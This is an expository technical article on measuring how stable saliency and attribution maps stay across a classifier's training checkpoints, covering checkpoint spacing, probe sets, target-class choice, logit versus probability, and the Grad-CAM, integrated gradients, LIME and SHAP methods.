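# Measuring how stable saliency explanations are across training checkpoints

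## What it means for an explanation to be stable during training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as pneumonia or healthy lungs. A saliency map, also known as an attribution map, scores each pixel or region of the picture by how much it contributed to that output. People usually draw such a map once, for the finished classifier. But training adjusts the classifier in many small steps, and anyone who has saved copies along the way can draw a map of the same picture for each copy. Measuring stability across training means measuring how similar those maps are.

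Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained several classifiers to label chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They ask the reader to imagine one that correctly labels an image as COVID-19 pneumonia, with a saliency map that highlights hazy patches in both lungs. After further training, the label is still correct, but the map highlights different parts of the image.

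### Training, weights and checkpoints

An image classifier multiplies pixel values by a large set of numbers called weights, combines the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce a score for each class. Training is the search for good weights. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of labelled images, and the training software measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels. In the backward pass, the software calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. An epoch is one complete pass through the training images.

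A new network starts from random weights and cannot classify anything. Engineers often start instead with weights already trained on another task and continue training them on the new one, which is called fine-tuning. Elangovan and Ting fine-tuned networks that had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the first ten epochs on X-rays, they kept most of each network fixed, and for the next ten they let training change more of its layers.

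A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Engineers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume an interrupted run, but each checkpoint can also be used as a model. NTIA's *Glossary*, from the US agency for telecommunications policy, counts weights from intermediate checkpoints as a type of model weights, alongside those of fine-tuned models. Loading the file from epoch 8 gives a working classifier that labels images as it did at that point in training, and its predictions can be explained.

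### Attribution maps and how people make them

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) defines a saliency map for an image as a grid the size of the picture that gives each pixel's relative importance to the prediction. Similarly, a saliency map for a text classifier has one score per token (a word or piece of a word), and a map for a model that reads a table has one per column.

These explanations are "post hoc", meaning that they come from applying a separate procedure to an existing network that was not designed to be readable. The procedure does not show the network's full calculation. According to *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley et al., 2023), most such methods approximate the complicated model near one input with a simple linear model and take the importance scores from that approximation.

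Four methods appear often, and two of them use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when some quantity changes slightly.

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap by summing the activation maps of one layer, each weighted by its average gradient for the chosen class. Integrated gradients sums the gradient at each pixel over small steps from a blank image to the real one. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered versions of the input. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for splitting a payoff among players according to what each one adds.

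### Three different questions about stability

A saliency map depends on the input, the model's weights, and the explanation method and its settings. Researchers have used "stability" to mean stability under changes to nearly every combination of these, which makes the literature harder to read.

Some stability tests hold the network fixed and perturb the input, for example by adding faint noise to an X-ray. They then check whether the saliency map changes. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) uses "saliency stability" in this sense. For a training method called PMH, it reports a cosine similarity of 0.718 between maps of clean and noisy chest X-rays, where 1 means that two maps have the same pattern of scores. This kind of test needs only one checkpoint and doesn't use the network's training history.

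Other studies retrain the model with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. They then kept models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and texts that all of those models labelled alike. Their explanation method has no randomness of its own, so any disagreement between explanations had to come from training. The amount of disagreement depended on the task. When a single first name decided the class, each model's explanation matched the average of the others almost perfectly. For a class marked only by the absence of a telltale name, the correlation dropped to about 0.7. *Hypothesis Class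 Determines Explanation* (2026) cites earlier work in which SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the methods that concern us, were also volatile from one seed to the next.

Instability from training is easy to confuse with randomness in the explainer. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) separated the two by training five networks for each of several online courses, then running the explainer five times on the best of them. The importance scores varied greatly with the network's seed but much less with the explainer's seed, which had almost no effect for two of the courses.

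Stability during training concerns how saliency maps change across the checkpoints of a single run, with one network and one seed. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, give a small example from number theory. Their network sorts elliptic curves (a family of equations) into two classes, using 1,229 numbers per curve, one for each prime below 10,000. At epoch 1 the saliency map is noise. By epoch 4 it is smooth, and by epoch 7 it has concentrated on the small primes, where the averages of the two classes differ most. They call this "a movie rather than a snapshot". However, they judge the changes by eye, and it is harder to measure how much the map changed between checkpoints.

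Comparing saliency maps between checkpoints of one training run measures something different from comparing them between seeds. Maps from two networks trained with different seeds may disagree simply because the data allow several ways to reach the same accuracy. The network at epoch 19, however, developed from the network at epoch 8, so if their maps disagree and the explanation method is not the cause, something in the network changed between those epochs. The change is not necessarily a fault, because training starts from random weights, which contain nothing worth preserving.

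Meyer and colleagues propose terms that would be helpful if more people used them. They use "robustness" when the model is fixed, as when someone perturbs the input, and "stability" when the model changes. Stability therefore covers both retraining and changes during a single training run. Their experiments update a model trained on one dataset using a slightly different one, so the results may not hold for successive checkpoints trained on the same data.

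### Why people measure it

One reason to measure explanation stability is to choose among checkpoints, since a training run often produces several with nearly equal accuracy. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, suggests using the earliest epoch after which the saliency maps stay stable as a signal for when to stop fine-tuning. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, likewise favor the checkpoint with more stable explanations when accuracy is comparable. In their test on simulated electricity-demand data, the checkpoint selected by their score also had the lowest prediction error. This is mild evidence at best, because it shows that the criterion did no harm there but leaves open whether it would ever lead to a better choice.

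More worryingly, accuracy can hide a change in what the predictions depend on. Elangovan and Ting compared saliency maps only for the 2,430 of 3,354 X-rays that all three of their networks classified correctly at both epoch 8 and epoch 19. Accuracy on those images was therefore 100% at both epochs, but the maps still changed. For ResNet50V2, the regions highlighted by a variant of Grad-CAM at the two epochs shared only 0.383 of the total area they covered.

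Dhayalkar deliberately planted a shortcut by giving each training sentence an 80% chance of receiving an artificial marker that matched its label. The validation sentences, held back for testing, had no markers. During fine-tuning, the marker's share of the total attribution rose to a peak while validation accuracy stayed high. I think this is good evidence that saliency maps can expose a shortcut, but weaker evidence for drift scores.

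A drift score shows that a saliency map moved, but not where. The informative number was the marker's share of the saliency, which one can compute only after locating the shortcut.

Stability also matters to the people who receive the explanations. Meyer and colleagues describe a loan applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a refusal and sets about earning more. Meanwhile, the lender updates its model and credit score becomes the main factor, so the applicant is less likely to benefit from following the advice. For these people, the relevant comparison is between the model version that produced the old explanation and the version that replaces it, regardless of what happened in between.

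### Names in use, and why their numbers do not convert

Research on this topic goes by several names, and the same name can mean different things. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, use "explanation drift" for networks that learn one task after another. The network stays accurate while its saliency map shifts, for instance from a bird's beak to the foliage behind it. Sengupta and colleagues use the same phrase for the change in a map after almost any small disturbance, including noise in the input. The "Attribution Drift Score" in *TriGuard* (2025) does not measure change during training, but the difference between two integrated-gradients maps of one input, one computed from an all-black starting image and the other from a blurred copy of the input.

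| Name | Source | Maps compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation drift | Dhayalkar | Consecutive epochs of one run | One minus Spearman's rank correlation |
| Semantic drift | Elangovan and Ting | Epochs 8 and 19 of one run | Mainly the overlap of highlighted regions (IoU) |
| Model-evolution consistency | Sengupta and colleagues | Successive checkpoints, or different seeds | 1 / (1 + distance between the maps) |

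Spearman's correlation compares how two maps rank the features. It is 1 when the order is the same, 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when the order is completely reversed. IoU (intersection over union) is the shared area divided by the total area covered. A score of 0.5 therefore means different things in different rows. For example, if the distance in the last row is one minus Spearman's correlation, two maps with unrelated rankings score 0.5, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate agreement.

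Even within a single study, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of networks by how stable their explanations are. Using a method called LayerCAM, Elangovan and Ting found the highest IoU for InceptionV3 (0.777), followed by DenseNet201 (0.699) and ResNet50V2 (0.519). They also computed the ordinary correlation between the scores in the two maps, which was highest for ResNet50V2 (0.403), followed by DenseNet201 (0.368) and InceptionV3 (0.220).

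### The steps of a measurement

No standard protocol exists, but the work breaks down into the same steps whatever the name on the result:

1. Choose the checkpoints, and a fixed set of inputs (the probe set) to explain at every one of them.
2. Compute the maps, with the same method and settings throughout.
3. Score the agreement between maps of the same input.
4. Set baselines, such as the score that unrelated maps would get by chance and the score that two runs of the method get on one checkpoint.
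5. Summarise the scores over the probe set and over the run.
6. Interpret the result alongside what the predictions did.

The probe set stays fixed so that changes in the maps reflect changes in the network rather than in the examples. Dhayalkar used the same 500 validation texts at every epoch. Dhayalkar's published algorithm takes saved checkpoints and produces a summary of the whole run, but it does not include a comparison with outside baselines. It sets the threshold for "low" drift at the run's own median drift, so a run can count as settled relative to its other epochs even if its maps are still changing substantially.

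## Choosing the checkpoints, the inputs and the output to explain

Dhayalkar fine-tuned for five epochs and compared the checkpoints saved after each one, so every drift curve has four points, starting with the change from epoch 1 to epoch 2. The curves omit the change from the pretrained network to the end of epoch 1, which may have been the largest of the run. Researchers make decisions like this before computing any saliency maps, and most are hard to undo afterwards.

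### Which checkpoints to save

Networks change fastest at the start of training. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) followed a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The weights changed substantially within the first ten updates. Accuracy reached 55% after 400 updates, or one epoch, and 91.5% by the end of training. Checkpoints saved only once per epoch would miss the changes within that first epoch.

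The usual remedy is logarithmic spacing, in which each step number is a fixed multiple of the one before. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of language models for research on training. They saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every 1,000th step, for 154 checkpoints per model. Later papers use subsets of these checkpoints. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses 29 log-spaced checkpoints, including step 0. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses every 1,000th step from 7,000 to 129,000, which leaves out the early phase.

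In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) criticise checkpoint schedules that switch abruptly from one interval to another, including Pythia's. In their own million-step runs, the gap between checkpoints grew smoothly from 100 steps to 25,000. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) combines evenly spaced checkpoints with logarithmically spaced ones, which gives 2,203 checkpoints for a run of 150,000 steps. Few people would have enough compute to produce LIME maps for that many.

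The untrained network is worth saving in any case, because it adds only one file and its maps show what the explanation method produces before the network has learned anything. In fine-tuning, the equivalent is the pretrained network, usually with a new output layer whose weights are still random.

That output layer makes early maps harder to interpret. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that the output layer of Pythia-1B lagged behind the rest of the network early in pretraining. Replacing only the step-256 output layer with the one from step 1,000 lowered the prediction error by 1.50 nats, a large improvement. An early map can therefore change because the output layer has caught up, even if the earlier layers process the input as before.

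Agreement scores also depend on the gap between checkpoints. Suppose that maps 100 steps apart have a correlation of 0.98. If the changes are random and keep accumulating, maps 1,000 steps apart will have a correlation of about 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82. If the map only fluctuates around a fixed pattern, the correlation will still be about 0.98. We need to know which of these is happening to convert a score from one gap to the other. On a doubling schedule, the gap also grows during training. The comparison of steps 1 and 2 covers one update, while that of steps 256 and 512 covers 256, so a flat drift curve suggests that the change per update is slowing down.

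*Mode Dynamics* (2026) tests the effect of checkpoint spacing, though on weights rather than saliency maps. It recorded a small language model every 100 steps and identified the five directions of weight change that most affected the model's outputs, then repeated the analysis on thinned records of the same runs. The overlap with the original five directions was 0.850 at 200-step spacing, 0.743 at 500 and 0.527 at 1,000. Anyone comparing two runs should thin the denser record until the step numbers match, and report the spacing beside every score.

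Some moments in training need a checkpoint on either side, such as the fixed epochs at which many schedules cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) attributes most of the gain in accuracy after such cuts to the network learning more complex patterns. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), an ImageNet run cut the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs, and the rate at which the network forgot examples took about two epochs to return to normal. Neither study measured saliency maps, but the new patterns could plausibly increase drift by changing the map. The smaller updates could also reduce drift, so a fall in drift just after a cut is poor evidence that the explanation has settled.

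Unfreezing layers has a similar effect. Elangovan and Ting compared a checkpoint from before they unfroze layers with one from after, choosing the pair to maximise the contrast. Their scores therefore reflect a deliberate change of training regime plus several more epochs, and provide little information about ordinary drift from one epoch to the next.

### The probe set

The inputs should be a fixed list, each scored separately before any averaging. Howard and colleagues instead average the saliency over all held-out curves that the network currently assigns to a class. As the network improves, curves move from one class to the other, so the average can change even if each curve's saliency map stays the same.

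Held-out inputs are the sensible default, because they show what the network relies on in new cases. Training inputs are useful for other purposes, such as following the planted markers, for which Dhayalkar needed a second probe set of 200 training texts. A network may also memorise its training examples, which is a good reason to report the two sets separately. For one experiment, *Mode Dynamics* fixes the test images, one per class, before anyone looks at a reconstruction score on them. This takes no extra work and prevents people from picking inputs that make the result look better.

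The number of inputs needed depends on how much the scores vary between them. In Elangovan and Ting's data, the standard deviation of the overlap score across images was about 0.17. If the images are independent, the average over 50 of them has a margin of error of roughly ±0.05, and the average over 500 has a margin of roughly ±0.015. So 50 inputs are enough to detect a large drop but not a difference of 0.02 between neighbouring epochs. Reducing the uncertainty due to variation between training runs requires more runs, not more inputs.

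Class balance matters too, since common classes dominate a plain average. Elangovan and Ting weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. Tuberculosis, with 4.2% of the test images, received a weight of 0.528, so at most about 140 images determined over half of the final score. Equal weights for the five classes would have been a milder correction. A probe set with equal numbers of images per class is better still, as is a separate drift curve for each class, which Dhayalkar suggests.

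Finally, the network must be in evaluation mode. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random units on every pass in training mode, so two maps of the same image from the same checkpoint would differ. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network. In training mode it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the map of one X-ray depends on the others processed with it. Evaluation mode turns dropout off and makes batch normalisation use the averages stored in the checkpoint. The software can still compute gradients in this mode. Random crops and flips of the input should also be off.

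### Which class to explain

A saliency map explains the score of one class. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people almost always choose the class that the network predicts. This is natural for a single finished model, but across checkpoints it can produce a spurious jump in the map when the prediction changes.

In this invented example, a classifier scores an X-ray by adding up the evidence from each of its four regions. The table gives each region's contribution to two class scores at neighbouring epochs.

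| Region | Pneumonia, epoch 8 | Pneumonia, epoch 9 | COVID-19, epoch 8 | COVID-19, epoch 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Upper right | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lower left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lower right | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total score | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

No contribution changes by more than 0.1, and the order of the regions within each class stays the same, so Spearman's correlation between the two epochs is 1 for both classes. But the predicted label changes from pneumonia to COVID-19, so explaining the predicted class at each epoch means comparing the first column of numbers with the last. The order of the regions is exactly reversed between those columns, which gives a correlation of −1.

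The jump does not mean that the method is faulty, because a method should be able to give different maps for different classes, which *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) treats as a virtue. The mistake is to attribute the jump to a change in the network when it comes from explaining a different class.

Explaining the true class at every checkpoint, as Dhayalkar did, keeps the target fixed, but early maps then explain a class to which the network may assign a low probability. Explaining the class that the final checkpoint predicts also keeps the target fixed. This needs no labels and also explains the final model's wrong predictions, but it is possible only once training has ended. The class that each checkpoint predicts is the right choice for studying what users would see after an update, since they receive an explanation of the new version's prediction.

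### Logit or probability

The raw score for a class is its logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and software can explain either number. The two can give quite different maps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map for the probability of class *c* is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(E_c - E_k)$$

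Here *E* with a subscript is a class's logit map and *p* is the class's probability. The probability map shows what favours the class over its rivals, weighted by how likely each rival is. Suppose the network gives pneumonia 60% at two checkpoints, while its main rival at 35% changes from tuberculosis to COVID-19. The calculation first subtracts mostly the tuberculosis map and later mostly the COVID-19 map. The probability map can therefore change a lot even if every class's logit map stays the same. The whole map also shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain, which is common late in training.

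Logits also have a weakness, which *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) illustrates with a deliberately altered network. Every logit in this network includes the same extra term, which depends on one corner of an internal layer. The term badly distorts the logit heatmaps but leaves the probabilities exactly the same. A shared term like this could also drift between checkpoints in ordinary training, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities and so does nothing to keep the term constant.

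Advice on whether to explain logits or probabilities conflicts. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests logits for Grad-CAM, because the gradients of probabilities shrink as confidence rises, and probabilities for integrated gradients. The tests in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) favour the reverse. For checkpoint comparisons, a reasonable compromise is to subtract the average of all logits from the logit of interest. This removes any term the logits share, and the gradient of the result does not shrink as confidence rises. The choice has to be the same at every checkpoint.

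### The prediction filter

Many researchers keep only inputs on which the compared checkpoints give the same prediction, or the correct one. This removes a confound, because a network's map ought to change when the network corrects an error, and mixing such cases with unchanged predictions makes the average hard to interpret. Elangovan and Ting applied a strict version of this filter across all three of their networks.

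Filtering the inputs biases the sample toward easy ones, which may inflate stability scores. The evidence for this is indirect. Across a million words in context, Chang and colleagues found that the words their language models predicted worst at the end of training also tended to have the least steady predictions late in training, with a correlation of 0.46. If saliency maps behave like predictions, scores from filtered inputs will make a network look more stable than it is.

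Keeping only the images that the network classifies correctly at every checkpoint discards more of them when early checkpoints are included. In Frankle and colleagues' run, accuracy was 55% after one epoch and 91.5% at the end, so the network classified between 46.5% and 55% of the images correctly at both points. An untrained network with ten classes gets only about 10% right, by luck, so including it would leave at most about a tenth of the images, selected almost arbitrarily. Filtering each pair of checkpoints separately keeps more images, but then the set of images changes from point to point along the drift curve.

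*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) shows that requiring the network's top class to stay the same can exclude a large share of image pairs. The benchmark compares maps of an original and an altered image, using one trained network at a time, so it does not measure change during training. The alterations are a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brightening, random noise and JPEG compression. The benchmark scores only the pairs that keep the same top class and reports the share retained alongside the stability scores.

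On ImageNet, the four networks kept their prediction for 70–73% of images after noise and 36–68% after rotation. For shifts, brightening and compression, the figure was below 0.1% for every network. This is suspiciously low, since ordinary image classifiers usually tolerate a small shift, and it may reflect an error in the image processing. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* marks such near-empty cells and warns readers to interpret them cautiously. Across its three datasets, 32 of the 60 combinations of network and alteration fall below 0.1%. The main paper gives the smallest retained set as 553 pairs, but 0.1% of its 40,000 ImageNet images would be only 40.

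The noise and rotation results are more usable. The composite score averages three measures: similarity of local image structure, Spearman's correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the Jaccard overlap of the 100 highest-scoring values. These are the ImageNet averages over the four networks, calculated from the supplement:

| Method | Noise | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.76 |
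| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| GradientSHAP (a gradient-based estimate of SHAP) | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Grad-CAM ranked first and LIME last for every network and dataset under both alterations. The main paper's averages differ from the supplement's, though Grad-CAM leads in both. The paper's Spearman figures need careful reading because they are rescaled so that 0.5 means the rankings are unrelated. The 0.603 for integrated gradients on ImageNet corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.21, and Grad-CAM's 0.966 corresponds to 0.93.

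Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM does well because its coarse 7×7 grid smooths over small changes. A coarse grid would also help across checkpoints, but this isn't evidence that the explanation is more accurate. The rotation scores are less applicable to checkpoint comparisons. Rotating an image should rotate its map, but the benchmark compares the original and rotated images' maps without rotating one back. Checkpoint comparisons don't have this problem because the image stays the same.

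Their filter checks only the top class, so an input passes even if the network's confidence in that class rises from 51% to 99%. Training routinely produces changes of that size, and they can alter a probability map considerably. This limitation therefore matters more during training than in their own tests.

It is best to report the unfiltered score, the filtered score and the share of inputs retained for every pair of checkpoints. Readers can then calculate the average agreement on the excluded inputs. For example, if average agreement is 0.60 over all inputs and 0.72 over the 70% that pass the filter, it is 0.32 over the other 30%.

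## Computing attribution maps that can be compared

An attribution map can change between two checkpoints even if the network uses the image the same way at both. Some methods draw random samples, so a second run gives a different map. Others depend on an internal layer, which training can rearrange without affecting the output.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls an attribution method "implementation invariant" if it always gives the same map for two networks whose outputs are equal for every possible input. If the map from such a method changes between checkpoints, the network's outputs must have changed for at least some inputs, though possibly only for ones no user would submit. Grad-CAM lacks this property, but integrated gradients has it, and so does LIME apart from its random sampling, because LIME uses only the network's outputs.

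### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and its feature maps still record where those patterns are.

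One forward pass gives the feature maps *A* and the logit *y* of class *c*. A partial backward pass then gives the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of every feature map. The average gradient over the *Z* cells of feature map *k* is that map's weight. The attribution map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values replaced by zero (the ReLU function):

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

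The grid is only 14×14 in the older networks of the original paper, and 7×7 in a ResNet-50 with 224×224 input images. Software usually enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolation, so for the ResNet-50, 49 values determine all 50,176 pixels. A correlation over the pixels therefore seems to rest on about a thousand times more data than it does, which makes its p-value worthless. Comparing the 49 cells directly is simpler.

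The ReLU sets every negative cell to zero, which creates ties and sometimes leaves the whole map at zero. ResNets average each feature map and pass the averages to a linear output layer, so the logit minus its constant bias is proportional to the average of the map before the ReLU. An all-zero map is therefore possible only if the logit minus its bias is zero or negative, which is most likely early in training, when the network does not yet favour the true class. A rank correlation with an all-zero map is undefined because no cell ranks above another, and code that silently skips these inputs changes the probe set from one checkpoint to the next. Saving the map before the ReLU avoids most of these problems.

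The explained layer also changes during training. Suppose every cell of one feature map rises by the same amount, and the bias of the output layer changes to cancel the rise. The logit stays the same for every picture, but every cell of the weighted sum shifts by a constant, so the ReLU sets a different set of cells to zero. The map before the ReLU is again safer, because adding a constant does not change how the cells rank.

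While the explained layer and all earlier layers are frozen, as in the early epochs of many fine-tuning runs, only the weights α can change the attribution map. After unfreezing, the feature maps can change too. The explained layer has to be the same at every checkpoint because Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers distinguish much less well between classes.

### Integrated gradients

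Plain gradients miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

Integrated gradients instead follows a straight line from a baseline *x′*, such as a black image, to the real input *x*, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

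$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The exact scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, can be used to check whether *m*, the number of steps, is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. DEEL-AI's implementation of integrated gradients uses 50 steps by default.

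A number of steps that suits one checkpoint may be too small for another. For example, a late checkpoint's output might rise from 0 to 1 within the first 1% of the path and then level off. With 50 steps, the first gradient comes from the 2% point, so the calculation misses the rise and gives every pixel a score of zero. Running the completeness check at every checkpoint catches this error. The largest *m* that any checkpoint needs should then be used for all of them. The check compares only totals, so it can miss errors that cancel out across pixels. It is therefore also worth doubling *m* on a few inputs to see whether the ranking changes.

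The baseline has to stay fixed, but even a fixed baseline can contribute to drift. Suppose the network gives a black image a 20% probability of pneumonia at epoch 1 and 1% at epoch 10. The scores for an X-ray then add up to a different total, partly because the network's response to black images has changed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is near zero, which can be checked at each checkpoint with a single forward pass.

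*TriGuard* reports distances of 0.42 to 10.95 between maps computed from a black baseline and maps computed from a blurred one, across 15 combinations of network and dataset. These distances depend on the size of the scores, so they do not show which network is most sensitive to the baseline. Changing the training objective of a small digit classifier cut the distance from 16.64 to 1.73, so the effect of the baseline depends on the weights as well as the image.

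The factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) can also make maps look more stable than they are. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero at every checkpoint, and bright pixels tend to have large positive or negative scores. Maps of the same X-ray from different checkpoints therefore share some of its brightness pattern, especially when they show absolute values.

With text, unlike pictures, the point *x* at the end of the path moves between checkpoints even though the input stays the same. This is because a language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that are themselves weights. The usual baseline for text is a list of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues justify by observing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. That argument is weak for a checkpoint from the first few hundred steps of pretraining.

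### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a method for any classifier. For a picture it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. A mask of ones and zeros records which superpixels remain.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and note the probability of the chosen class.
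4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the mask, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution scores. In symbols, LIME chooses the model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is its mask, *f* is the classifier and *D* is a distance. The term Ω limits the explanation's complexity. The original version does this by keeping only *K* superpixels.

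The superpixels depend only on the image, so one can compute them once and reuse them across checkpoints. If they differ between checkpoints, the two maps score different regions and their rankings can't be compared. For the same reason, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) holds them fixed when it measures LIME's consistency, defined as the average Spearman correlation between runs with different random masks.

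The masks should be the same at both checkpoints too. Let the rows of a matrix *Z* be the masks, let Π hold their weights, and let *f*₁ and *f*₂ list the outputs of the two checkpoints for the altered copies. If the fit keeps all superpixels and has no other penalty, the difference between the two lists of coefficients is

$$w_2 - w_1 = (Z^\top \Pi Z)^{-1} Z^\top \Pi\,(f_2 - f_1)$$

If two checkpoints have the same outputs, using the same masks for both gives exactly the same map, whereas using different masks would not. However, shared masks also give the two maps similar sampling errors, so the maps may agree on features whose importance is poorly estimated in both. Repeating the comparison with several sets of masks, each shared by both maps, shows how much the result depends on the masks.

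Keeping only *K* superpixels breaks this relationship, because a tiny change in the outputs can replace one selected superpixel with another, and all unselected superpixels have a score of zero. Keeping every superpixel is better for comparing checkpoints.

These precautions don't address the effect of the grey patches themselves. Few training pictures contain such patches, so training does little to control how the network responds to them, and that response can drift while predictions for ordinary pictures stay the same. A different fill, such as the average colour of the surrounding pixels, may give a different amount of drift. Trying two fills on part of the probe set would test this with little computation.

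A steady *R*², the share of variation that the linear fit explains, is poor evidence that a map has stayed steady across checkpoints. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment on a random forest with 12 input columns in which changing the representation of the numbers changed LIME's scores but hardly affected *R*².

### Three methods called SHAP

SHAP scores approximate Shapley values. Let *v*(*S*) be the network's average output when the features in a set *S* keep their real values and the others take values from a background set of examples. For *M* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

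$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in output when feature *i* joins the others, over every order in which the features could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that these values are the only additive scores with three properties. They sum to the prediction when added to a base value, they give missing features zero, and they are consistent. Consistency is particularly relevant to checkpoints. It means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its score cannot fall. LIME with its usual weights lacks this guarantee. Even with consistent scores, a feature can drop in rank if the scores of other features rise more.

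Shapley values depend heavily on the background set. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. If an applicant has worked for 5 years and the background average is 3, the score is twice the weight. If the background average is 6, the score is minus the weight, so its sign changes even though the model is the same. One should therefore save the background examples and reuse them rather than draw new ones from the current training batch.

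Several algorithms estimate these values, and papers often call any of them "SHAP".

**KernelSHAP** uses the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME, but replaces hidden features with background values and gives a set *S* the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With these weights, the fit recovers the Shapley values exactly if it includes every set. Excluding the empty and full sets, there are 2^*M* − 2 sets, and *RelShap* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP evaluates all of them when the sample budget is large enough. A model with 10 columns has 1,022 such sets, so 1,500 samples cover them all and leave no error from sampling the sets. A model with 12 columns has 4,094, and a picture divided into 49 regions has more than 500 trillion.

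**DeepSHAP** passes scores backwards through the network using rules adapted from an earlier method, DeepLIFT. It uses no random sampling once the background examples are fixed. The original version used the average input as its only reference, but *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that one should compute the scores separately for each background example and then average them. Two software versions may therefore give different maps of the same checkpoint. Sundararajan and colleagues also show that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks with identical outputs, a weakness that DeepSHAP probably inherits.

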